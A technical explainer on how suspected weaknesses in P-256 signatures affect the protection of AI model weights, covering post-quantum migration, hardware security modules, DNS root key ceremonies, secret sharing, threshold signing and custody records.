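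The danger from a weakened signature scheme depends on how much weaker it has become. For P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, the best published method of finding a private key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. An attacker who could do 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about ten trillion years. If a discovery cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same attacker would need about two weeks. At 2⁶⁴ steps, the attack would take about 18 seconds.

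A forger can sometimes obtain a valid signature without the private key. In 2008, researchers exploited a weakness in MD5, an old hash function, to build two certificates with the same hash. A real certificate authority signed the first, an ordinary website certificate. Because the hashes matched, the signature was also valid for the second, which made its holder a certificate authority.

### The disclosures of December 2026

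On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms are meant to resist quantum computers, which could compute today's private keys from public ones if anyone built a large enough machine. In its release, reposted by Design & Reuse as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA also gave a reason unrelated to quantum computers, writing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use.

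The same day, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said jointly that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name any algorithm. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster transition.

The next day, Google's Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authority keys that use ECDSA on P-256 from 15 March 2027. Visitors to a website whose certificate depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Mozilla announced a move away from the curve at almost the same time.

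On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing models they had not yet released, researchers at each company had independently discovered that certain cryptographic methods in use across the internet are weaker than people believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods and not in any one program, so a software patch will not remove them. The companies wrote that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weaker, by how much, or what an attack would cost.

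Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards that same week, and many readers confused these findings with it. The companies said the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the attack.

### What Chrome's deadline implies about P-256

There are reasons to suspect that P-256 is broken, although Chrome's choice of the curve does not show this. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He pointed to the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for, which includes EdDSA, another common family of elliptic-curve signatures, and ECDSA on every curve except P-384 and P-521. The list omits RSA, and the NSA accepts even 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment requires it.

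Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, interpreted the same list more cautiously. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack. An archived copy of the *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* confirms those requirements. But that guidance excluded both 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, which NIST had estimated to be the stronger of the two, so it does not explain why the NSA now tolerates only one of them.

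Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, offered an innocent explanation: some old software may support only 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may know of none that supports P-256 but not P-384. But he thought P-256 was probably weak, because Chrome will also keep trusting authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys. However, Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys, which would be hard to justify if anyone could break them easily.

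Google cited only "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks". According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Mozilla's cryptographers had not been told what the discoveries were. They assumed there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, and thought it might give well-equipped states a narrow way to attack valuable targets. An AI developer's weights could well be such a target.

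A browser maker can act on a suspected weakness when doing so causes little disruption. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline. Their replacements only need to come from authorities with other types of key.

The rule covers only publicly trusted certificate authorities. AI developers usually run private authorities for their internal services, and Chrome's deadline won't force them to change those. The rule also doesn't apply to curl, Python and the other programs that were slow to reject eMudhra's keys.

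### The same request, with a forger

An attacker who could quickly compute P-256 private keys from public keys could log in as the researcher who wanted to load a checkpoint. The attacker would first need the public key of her hardware security key. The identity service doesn't publish it, but anyone who sees one of her ECDSA login signatures and the signed message can narrow it down to a few candidates. The attacker could then answer the service's challenges from their own computer. Requiring her to touch the device wouldn't prevent this, because the service checks for a touch by reading a flag in the signed message, which the attacker can set.

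The issuer's key would be more useful to the attacker. Identity services commonly publish their public keys so that other services can check tokens. The attacker could compute the private key from the public one and then write any token he likes, as if he had stolen the key, so short token lifetimes wouldn't stop him.

Rotating the issuer's key helps only if services stop trusting each key before an attacker can compute it. Even then, the attacker may be able to do most of the work in advance, because every P-256 key uses the same curve. Logjam, a 2015 attack on an older method of key exchange, worked this way. Researchers spent a week on calculations for one widely shared 512-bit prime, after which they could compute each individual secret in about a minute.

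Revocation becomes less reliable too. An issuer normally revokes certificates by serial number, but it has no record of forged ones. It also signs its list of revoked certificates, so someone with its private key can sign a false list that omits them. Blocking the issuer's public key, as Chrome did with eMudhra, still works.

At the final check, the attacker could sign an attestation describing an approved machine that doesn't exist. A service relying on that signature would give the attacker the decryption key for the weights.

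Some protections would survive because they don't use elliptic curves, including passwords, random API keys and the cipher that encrypts stored weights, usually AES. However, an attacker who can forge a website's certificate and intercept its traffic could collect passwords and API keys as people send them.

Old custody records would lose much of their value. If a security officer signed a record in 2025 stating that two people were present when a key was made, a forger could later sign a different record with the same date. A hash of the original, stored beforehand where the forger can't change it, would expose the substitution, because the elliptic-curve weakness doesn't help anyone find a second record with that hash. A hash made after forgery becomes possible proves much less. Since Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their discovery dates, and others may have made the same discovery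 earlier, an outside auditor can't identify a safe cut-off date.

Hardware takes the longest to repair. Many processors check their startup software against a public key, or the hash of one, that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. The NSA warned that the algorithms used for this check can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the device.

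Garrett described a related problem with the trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that holds a computer's keys. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256, and RSA signing is much slower than P-256 signing. A stronger key could be stored on disk, but it would be easier to steal there. He estimated that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weak key in the chip is still the safer choice, but he had no way of knowing whether it does.

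### Where the chain uses elliptic curves

The specifications for model access differ in how closely they tie a system to P-256.

| Component | What its specification permits | Dependence on P-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and hardware security keys | WebAuthn supports several algorithms; the common choice, ES256, must use P-256 | High in practice; devices built only for the older U2F standard can use nothing else |
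| Signed tokens | The JSON Web Algorithms standard includes RSA, P-256, P-384 and P-521 | The issuer chooses |
| Workload certificates, which identify programs | SPIFFE, a common standard, does not require one curve | SPIRE, its reference software, uses P-256 by default |
| Processor attestation | Intel's usual format for SGX and TDX uses P-256; AMD's SEV-SNP uses P-384 | Depends on the manufacturer |

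An inventory has to record the algorithm each system actually uses. A developer can change the signing algorithm for its tokens with a software update, once every service that checks them supports the new one, but it can't do that for the attestation key inside a processor.

### ML-DSA, hash-based signatures and Merkle trees

NIST's main replacement for ECDSA is ML-DSA. Its public key contains a matrix *A* and a vector *t* = *A* × *s*₁ + *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are secret vectors with small entries. Without *s*₂, ordinary algebra would recover *s*₁. With the small errors that *s*₂ adds, no one knows an efficient way to recover *s*₁, even with a quantum computer.

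To sign a message, the owner picks a random vector *y*, computes *A* × *y* and rounds it. She hashes the rounded value with the message to get a challenge *c*, then computes *z* = *y* + *c* × *s*₁. If *z* could reveal something about *s*₁, she starts again with a new *y*. Otherwise *c* and *z* form the core of the signature. The verifier computes *A* × *z* − *c* × *t*, which equals *A* × *y* − *c* × *s*₂. Because *c* × *s*₂ is small, the verifier can use a few correction bits in the signature to recover the rounded value of *A* × *y*. The verifier then hashes that value with the message and checks that the result is *c*.

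Anthropic's published attack concerned lattice mathematics, the field to which problems of this kind belong. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic saw no practical break but had become somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. Valsorda called the result completely theoretical. The NSA did not change its recommendation of ML-DSA, so the result is a poor reason to stay with elliptic curves, though it does support keeping systems easy to update.

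Hash-based signatures don't use lattices. The owner hashes a secret *x* 255 times and publishes the result. To sign a byte *m*, the owner hashes *x* *m* times, and the verifier hashes that signature another 255 − *m* times to reach the published value. A forger could hash the signature further to sign a larger byte, so the owner also signs a checksum that decreases when any byte increases. Forging the lower checksum would require running the hash backwards.

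Each of these secrets can safely sign only one message. LMS and XMSS, two standard schemes, combine many one-time keys under one public key and keep a counter of the keys already used. If an operator restores the signer from an old backup, the counter can go back and the signer can reuse a key, which may allow forgery. These schemes therefore suit a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year in a controlled room better than a busy token service. The NSA's list, as given in slides by Stern (2026), likewise assigns ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, to general signatures and LMS or XMSS to software and firmware. Another NIST standard, SLH-DSA, needs no counter but has much larger signatures.

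| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| LMS, one compact setting for 1,024 signatures | 48 | 900 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |

Post-quantum signatures are large enough to cause practical problems. In the usual text encoding, the signature on a token would grow from 86 characters with P-256 to 3,227 with ML-DSA-44 or 6,170 with ML-DSA-87. Some web servers reject header lines longer than about 8,000 characters. *Cloudflare Adds Post-Quantum DNSSEC to 1.1.1.1 Resolver* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a similar problem in the internet's domain name system, whose usual transport is designed for short replies.

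A typical secure web connection carries about five signatures and two public keys, which take 448 bytes with P-256 and 14,724 with ML-DSA-44. Merkle Tree Certificates reduce the amount of data sent. The certificate authority hashes a large batch of certificates in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the tree head, covers the whole batch. It then signs the tree head. A website proves that its certificate is in the batch by sending the neighbouring hashes on the path to the top. For a batch of about a million, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Browsers can fetch signed tree heads in advance, so the large signature doesn't have to be sent with every connection. The website still needs its own post-quantum key to prove that the certificate belongs to it.

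### Which parts to move first

The order of migration depends on which losses are permanent and which replacements take longest. For a developer's chain, a sensible sequence would be:

1. Hash the existing custody records and store the hashes out of a forger's reach. This takes little time, and doing it later may be useless.
2. Protect traffic with hybrid key exchange, which combines an elliptic curve with the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM. Someone who records today's traffic could decrypt it years later, including any decryption keys for weights that passed over the network.
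3. Put post-quantum firmware signatures and attestation into hardware orders now, since a machine bought without them may run for years.
4. Update every service that checks signatures so that it can verify the new ones.
5. Replace the issuers' keys, starting with the root keys, and then the credentials of programs and people.
6. Remove the old root keys and algorithms from every service.

The chain gains little protection against forgery until the last step of the migration, when clients stop accepting the old root. Until then, as Hurst pointed out, forged certificates would still pass under the old root, even if a new one is installed. A service that accepts either an old signature or a new one is only as secure as the weaker scheme. Requiring both would avoid this, but it would make messages larger and add software to maintain.

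Replacing people's security keys requires a fresh identity check. If the researcher could enrol a post-quantum key just by logging in with her P-256 key, anyone who could forge P-256 signatures could log in as her and enrol their own key, and the new signature scheme would then protect the forger's access.

Where software doesn't yet support ML-DSA, Valsorda recommends the P-384 elliptic curve or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030.

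Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own migrations, once several years away, to the first half of 2027. They plan to finish critical systems earlier but have not said which systems count as critical. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that Cloudflare (2026), which carries traffic for many websites, moved its date from 2029 to 2027 and aims to be ready to issue the new kind of web certificate by the end of March. Pogorelec's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) notes that Google set a 2029 target in March 2026 and said it would prioritize authentication. For the US government's most important systems, Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) gives deadlines of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures.

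An AI developer can replace its issuer keys on its own schedule, but it depends on cloud companies and chip makers to replace the attestation keys in rented processors. Those companies' hardware may not be ready by the middle of 2027.

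## How is a key kept so that no single person can copy or use it?

An AI developer that replaces its issuer keys must decide where to keep the new private keys. On an ordinary server, a private key is a short file that an administrator can copy in a second, leaving the original unchanged. A hardware security module (HSM) makes copying much harder because it generates the key pair and signs messages inside a tamper-resistant case. A program sends in a message and gets back a signature without handling the key.

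An HSM does not by itself stop an authorised employee from using the key alone. Organisations therefore divide the means of activating the HSM among several people, who meet for a scripted "key ceremony". The fullest public record of such ceremonies comes from the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Signatures on DNS records lead back to a single root key. IANA, the part of the internet coordinating body ICANN that looks after this key, publishes its procedures, scripts and video. Much of IANA's practice also applies to an AI developer's private certificate authority, because it too has a root key that signs rarely and on which everything else depends.

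### What an HSM prevents and what its certificate covers

An HSM stores permissions with each key. In PKCS#11, a widely used programming interface for HSMs, a "sensitive" key can't leave the device in readable form. If the key is also not "extractable", the ordinary export command can't release it even in encrypted form.

A careless combination of permissions can undo this protection. Suppose an administrator marks signing key *S* as sensitive but extractable, so that staff can back it up, and lets a second key, *K*, both encrypt other keys and decrypt data. A user can ask the HSM to encrypt *S* under *K*, then submit the result as ordinary data to be decrypted with *K*. The HSM returns *S* in readable form. Jolyon Clulow described this attack in 2003, and the remedy is to give each key only one purpose.

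NIST's FIPS 140-3 standard rates cryptographic modules at four levels.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; pure software can qualify | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role |
| 3 | Hard enclosure; circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover | By individual identity |
| 4 | Sensors that detect intrusion from any side and erase keys; defences against abnormal temperature, voltage and induced faults | By more than one factor |

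Laboratories also check the module's algorithms, self-tests and handling of keys. They don't check whether the customer has set sensible permissions or who can send requests to the module. A key can also leak through side channels, such as electromagnetic emissions that depend on it. At Level 3 the laboratory reviews the manufacturer's documentation of its defences against these leaks, and only Level 4, the top level, has specific test requirements, according to the comparison in ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024).

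IANA's previous HSMs met Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2, but for their replacements it chose a Thales model that was going through certification at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. IANA believed that the main addition at Level 4 was active tamper monitoring, which needs constant power and so makes the battery a possible single point of failure. It also reasoned that if intruders reached the HSMs, it would respond the same way at either level. This reasoning is persuasive for a device that spends most of the year switched off in a safe, but less so for an HSM in a rented data centre, where another company's technician might have time alone with it.

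### A key ceremony at the DNS root

IANA uses the root key about four times a year. At each ceremony it signs the public keys that Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS, will use for everyday signing in the next quarter. The signatures cover nine successive slots of about ten days, and each signature is valid for 21 days. The HSMs can stay in the safe between ceremonies.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people in formal roles at a signing.

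| Role | What the person does or holds | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Ceremony Administrator | Carries out the script; holds a guard key that fits every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal Witness | Checks that the administrator follows the script | 2 |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | Knows the combination of the safe containing the HSMs | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | Knows the combination of the safe containing the deposit boxes | 1 |
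| Crypto Officer | Holds the other key to one deposit box, which contains a card for activating the HSM | 3 of 7 |
| System Administrator | Looks after the door controls, cameras and computers | 1 |

The ceremony then runs as follows:

1. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, since neither may enter alone.
2. The controllers open the two safes. The administrator and each officer use their two keys to open that officer's box.
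3. The participants compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the earlier record, then open the bags.
4. The administrator starts the signing computer, and three officers' cards activate the HSM.
5. The administrator loads Verisign's request. Either a Verisign representative reads out the request's hash, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, or the signing software verifies proof linking the request to the previous one.
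6. The HSM signs the keys. The administrator copies the results to portable media and deactivates the HSM.
7. Staff seal the HSM and cards in signed bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

When IANA generates a new root key, the administrator also announces its fingerprint, a hash of the public key, so each witness can later check it against the key IANA publishes. IANA generated the current root key, KSK-2024, in Culpeper, Virginia, on 26 April 2024, and posted the generation log with *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024).

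The most recent ceremony took place on 12 November 2026. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and the HSM's audit log. It also includes four signing logs. One covers the planned next stage of the current root key change, and the others cover extending a stage or backing out, so Verisign can switch to an alternative without waiting for another ceremony.

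The Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community. They don't work for IANA, ICANN or Verisign, so none of those organizations can order them to approve something. But they have no contractual duty to attend, and according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, IANA tries to have at least four officers present in case one can't carry out the task.

Even with this much preparation, ceremonies often depart from the script. An officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, called ceremony 57 the first without a recorded exception in the officer's two years in the role. IANA (2026) nevertheless announced that outside auditors had completed a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. Both can be true because IANA's rules allow for problems and require staff to document each departure and handle it as an incident.

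### Backups and Shamir's secret sharing

If the only HSM holding a root key breaks, the key is lost. HSMs therefore make wrapped backups, which are copies of the key encrypted under another key. Anyone who holds both the backup and the wrapping key can recover the root key, so the wrapping key needs to be guarded as carefully as the root key.

With its old HSMs, IANA encrypted the root key under a "storage master key" and gave seven people a share of that master key on smart cards. Any five of them could rebuild the master key. The seven kept their cards in bank deposit boxes or similar places, away from the encrypted backups in IANA's buildings. When couriers carried backups between the two sites, they all initialled each package. They were not supposed to travel as a group, and they checked the bags on arrival.

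The usual way to make such shares is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To divide the secret number 7 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* mod 11

The first person receives *f*(1) = 10, the second receives *f*(2) = 13 mod 11 = 2, and the third receives *f*(3) = 16 mod 11 = 5. Nobody receives the secret, *f*(0).

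Two points determine a line, so the first two people can find the secret. The slope is (2 − 10)/(2 − 1) = −8, which equals 3 mod 11. Moving back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The person with the share 10 knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10 mod 11. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the secret were 1, the slope would be 9. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, so all eleven remain equally likely. Cutting a 256-bit key in half is much worse, because each holder would have only 128 bits left to guess.

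For a threshold of five, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has four random coefficients, because five points are needed to determine the curve. Real systems also replace 11 with a number larger than any possible key.

The basic method can't detect a false share. If the second person submits 3 instead of 2, the group calculates a slope of 4 and the wrong secret, 6. A dealer can guard against this by publishing values that let the group check each share.

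A high threshold makes collusion harder but recovery less reliable. If each of seven holders has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable, fewer than five will be available about 2.6 percent of the time, and fewer than three only about 0.02 percent of the time. IANA's thresholds fit this trade-off. It requires three officers for routine signing, which must happen every quarter, but five share holders for recovery, which is needed less often.

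Replacing one holder is easy if the sealed card is intact, because the old holder can hand it over. If someone may have opened the card's bag, IANA advises treating the share as compromised. Issuing a new set of shares requires all seven holders to attend, and staff must install a new master key in every HSM.

### Threshold signing

Holders of Shamir shares must combine them to use the key, and the machine that combines them then has the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this by having each participant use a share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature that anyone can verify with the public key.

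The arithmetic is simplest for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes EdDSA. The signer computes

*s* = *k* + *c* × *d* mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *k* is a fresh secret nonce, and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. Let *d* be the 7 from the example and *n* be 11. The first two people can recover 7 as 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18 mod 11, so the first person's share has a weight of 2 and the second person's has a weight of −1. Suppose *c* = 4, and they choose the nonces 5 and 1.

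The first person computes 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which is 8 mod 11. The second computes 1 − 4 × 1 × 2 = −7, which is 4 mod 11. Their sum is 12, or 1 mod 11. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 5 + 1 = 6 would get the same answer, since 6 + 4 × 7 = 34, which is also 1 mod 11. Neither person has seen the other's share, and no machine has held the key.

The participants can also generate their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists. Practical protocols such as FROST add steps to stop a dishonest participant from exploiting the others' nonces.

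ECDSA is harder to divide because its formula multiplies two secrets, the private key and the inverse of the nonce. The protocols for dividing it are complicated, and programmers have made serious mistakes in them. In 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed BitForge, a set of flaws in several digital wallets that used threshold ECDSA. An attacker who controlled one participant could extract the full private key.

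An AI developer could use threshold signing for a token issuer that handles too many logins to have a key ceremony for each one. It might give key shares to three servers, run by different teams, and require two of them to sign each token. A thief who copied one server's memory would not get the key. But if the servers approved every request from the same login service, a thief who controlled that service could still get valid tokens.

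### Replacing and destroying the root key

IANA's old HSMs could not transfer a key to another manufacturer's device. In April 2023, IANA learned that their manufacturer was ending production and would offer no successor. IANA therefore had to change the root key in order to change its hardware. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), IANA had already generated a new key on the old devices in 2023, but retired it before it came into use.

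Changing the DNS root key takes years because the servers that check DNS signatures, called validating resolvers, must first add the new key to their trusted keys. Verisign published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025, alongside the existing key from 2017. Under the standard procedure, a resolver can add a new key after detecting it continuously for 30 days with a valid signature from the old one. ICANN and Verisign postponed the previous change by a year, to October 2018, because signals from some resolvers suggested that they weren't ready.

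The switch to KSK-2024 took place on 11 October 2026. ICANN said it had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. IANA is due to revoke the 2017 key on 11 January 2027.

Operators can reverse the change until that revocation. IANA must then keep a retired key for at least 30 days after its working period, in case something goes wrong. To destroy the key, staff delete it from each HSM, check that it is gone, and destroy every backup that contains it. ICANN planned to do this for the 2017 key at one site in the second quarter of 2027 and at the other in the third.

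Destroying a key matters even after it is revoked, because some systems keep trusting it. About 3.5 percent of the resolvers that reported their trusted keys in 2026 still listed the original root key from 2010, which IANA revoked in 2019. An attacker with a surviving copy of the private half might be able to use it against those resolvers.

IANA also destroys old hardware. Its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of critical components from two HSMs that August.

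### Key attestation

A customer or certificate authority that did not attend the key ceremony needs evidence beyond witnesses' reports that an HSM generated the key. Many HSMs can provide this through attestation, a signed statement by the device about a key it holds.

At the factory, the manufacturer installs an attestation key in the HSM and signs a certificate for it with its own root key. When the owner generates a signing key, the HSM can use its attestation key to sign a statement containing the new public key and facts about the private key, such as whether the device generated or imported it and whether it can be exported.

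The certificate authority checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature on the statement. It then confirms that the public key in the statement matches the one in the certificate request. Otherwise, an applicant could submit a genuine attestation for one key while requesting a certificate for another. Attestation could also have distinguished eMudhra's re-imported keys from the originals. Since 2023, the industry rules for publicly trusted code-signing certificates have required customers to keep their keys in suitable hardware, and attestation is one accepted way to prove that they do.

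All this evidence depends on the manufacturer's root key. Anyone who steals that key can certify an invented HSM and make it attest falsely that a key stored in an ordinary file is inside it. The manufacturer could do the same, or a government might compel it to. Someone who extracted the attestation key from one genuine device could also forge attestations in that device's name, although the manufacturer could limit the damage by revoking the device's certificate.

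An attestation that a key is "non-exportable" may be true even if other devices hold the same key. ICANN described the old root key as "not exportable". The key could not leave the HSM manufacturer's system, but copies existed in several HSMs at two sites and in encrypted backups. A buyer therefore has to ask which backup and cloning functions don't count as export.

### Where an HSM's protection stops

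An HSM will sign a malicious request if it comes from an authorised program. Programs commonly send the HSM only a hash of the message, which doesn't show whether a token is for a researcher or an intruder. In 2011, someone who had broken into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained more than 500 fraudulent certificates, although HSMs held the signing keys. IANA can have a representative read out a hash before each signing, but an AI developer can't do that for every token, so it has to rely on automatic limits and on comparing the HSM's log with the requests it meant to approve.

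HSMs also run software, which can have bugs. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of the hardware wallet maker Ledger showed that they could take over one manufacturer's HSM by sending commands through its normal interface, without logging in. They extracted all its secrets and installed modified firmware with a backdoor that survived updates. The attack bypassed every permission and quorum that the firmware enforced. The manufacturer fixed the flaws. Such an attack would not have exposed a key split into Shamir shares kept in separate places, because a flaw in an HSM's firmware does not reveal shares stored elsewhere.

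Side channels can expose a key without any malicious command. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, extracted private ECDSA keys from an Infineon secure chip used in the YubiKey 5 security key. The chip inverts a secret nonce for each signature. The time this takes depends on the numbers involved, and a probe near the chip can detect the differences in its electromagnetic emissions.

The chip first multiplies the nonce by a random 32-bit number to hide it. Roche explains in *EUCLEAK* that the timing leak is enough to recover this product. The attacker then has about four billion possible multipliers to test, which an ordinary computer can do. Once the attacker has the nonce, they can calculate the private key from the signature equation.

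The affected products included an HSM, the YubiHSM 2. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists it with firmware before version 2.4.0, along with the YubiKey 5 before 5.7.0, and notes that the attack needs physical access and expensive equipment. In a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security (2024), Roche estimated that the weakness had existed for more than 14 years and passed through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. Those evaluations used a different scheme from FIPS 140-3, one that puts more emphasis on such attacks.

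*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group has since reproduced the attack for a client. Infineon has corrected its software, but owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so they have to replace older models. The danger is greatest for devices that people carry, because a thief could extract the key and return the device before its owner noticed. An HSM in a guarded room is harder to reach, though people who repair or transport it may have the opportunity to attack it.

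Backups can be an easier target than the HSM. An HSM can lock after ten wrong PINs, but a thief can try passwords against a stolen backup file indefinitely. If the owner picked the password at random from 2⁴⁰ possibilities, a thief who can test a billion a second will find it within about 18 minutes.

IANA's new HSMs avoid this by making backups only to dedicated backup HSMs. IANA introduced four of these in April 2024 and planned a fifth for February 2026, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026). But the new design combines activating the HSMs and encrypting the backups, which used to have separate keys. As a result, the Virginia and California sites have identical credentials. ICANN accepted this because each officer's deposit-box key still works at only one site. The separation between the sites therefore depends more on the deposit-box locks than it did before.

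Emergency access creates a similar dependence. IANA forces a safe open if both controllers forget its combination, and forces a deposit box open if an officer loses the key. The activation cards are in those boxes, so a burglar who could force open both safes and three boxes could probably activate the HSM without any officer, but would leave damage. During the pandemic in 2020, some officers sent their keys to IANA's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. The staff then signed enough material for nine months. This kept the DNS working, but during that ceremony one organisation physically held everything it needed to use the key.

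### The keys that encrypt model weights

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries, applies these methods to AI. It recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM for decryption on demand. For archived copies of each model release, it advises keeping the keys in a vault or HSM so that nobody can get both the keys and the encrypted model from the same place. It also recommends two-person control over access to weights.

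The guidance is for organisations that run models built by someone else, particularly on their own premises or in a private cloud. Its reasoning applies at least as strongly to the developer, which holds the original weights. The guidance does not set a FIPS level or explain how to back up the keys. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* similarly recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights without specifying a device.

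*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft meant to protect against the most capable state attackers, is more demanding. It would require AI processors to have their own secure element for keys, which the host computer couldn't read. It also calls for network links between sites to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers and certified to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above, so that a firmware flaw in one supplier's product would not be enough to expose the traffic.

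Model weights are usually protected with envelope encryption, in which a server encrypts the weights with a random data key and the HSM encrypts that data key with a wrapping key that never leaves the device. To load the model, a machine sends the encrypted data key to the HSM and receives the decrypted key. The HSM rarely encrypts the weights itself because, at 100 megabytes a second, it would need nearly three hours to process one terabyte.

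The HSM protects the wrapping key throughout, but the data key enters the memory of every machine that decrypts the weights. Anyone who copies the data key from that memory and has the encrypted weights can decrypt them without the HSM. Using a different data key for each model or checkpoint limits how much one stolen key can decrypt. The developer still has to decide which machines may receive a data key.

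## What can custody records prove about who held a key?

The key that wraps a model's data keys may stay in use for years after the ceremony that created it. In that time, staff back it up, move it to new hardware and hand it over to colleagues, and programs use it thousands of times. Anyone investigating a suspected theft has to reconstruct all of this. Custody provenance is the evidence of a key's history from generation to destruction. It resembles the log police keep of everyone who handles a sealed evidence bag, except that a key can be in several places at once.

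### The fields of a custody record

A useful record has at least eight fields. The right-hand column gives a source other than the entry's writer, because an entry that nothing else can confirm is only as reliable as whoever wrote it.

| Field | What to write down | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Key identifier | A hash of the public key, or the HSM's own identifier if there is no public key | Certificates issued for the key |
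| Generating device | Model, serial number, firmware version | Purchase and inventory records |
| Attestation | The device's signed statement about the key | The manufacturer's root key |
| Custodians | Who could activate or administer the key, and when | Staff records, door and safe logs |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, with its exact details | The approval service's log |
| Uses | Each signature or decryption, and the program that asked for it | The HSM's audit log |
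| Transfers | Backups, exports and moves between devices | The receiving device's log |
| Destruction | Every device and backup erased | The list of transfers |

A label is a poor key identifier because two objects can share one and hold different data, as eMudhra found. Recording the firmware version matters because someone may find a flaw in the device years later. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026) describes a system of signed receipts for AI agents on Android phones. Each receipt includes the phone's security patch level and whether the phone's secure chip holds the signing key.

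Staff should write each entry when the event happens. The compliance guidance that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises also recommends this, along with recording the classification of the data involved and the outcome of any policy check.

### Hash chains

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log file can remove an embarrassing line. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next one:

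*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, ‖ joins two strings, SHA-256 is a standard hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has three entries for a signing key: an HSM generated it, an administrator backed it up to a second HSM, and a program used it to sign a release. If the administrator deletes the second entry to hide the backup, the third entry's stored hash no longer matches the hash recomputed from the remaining entries.

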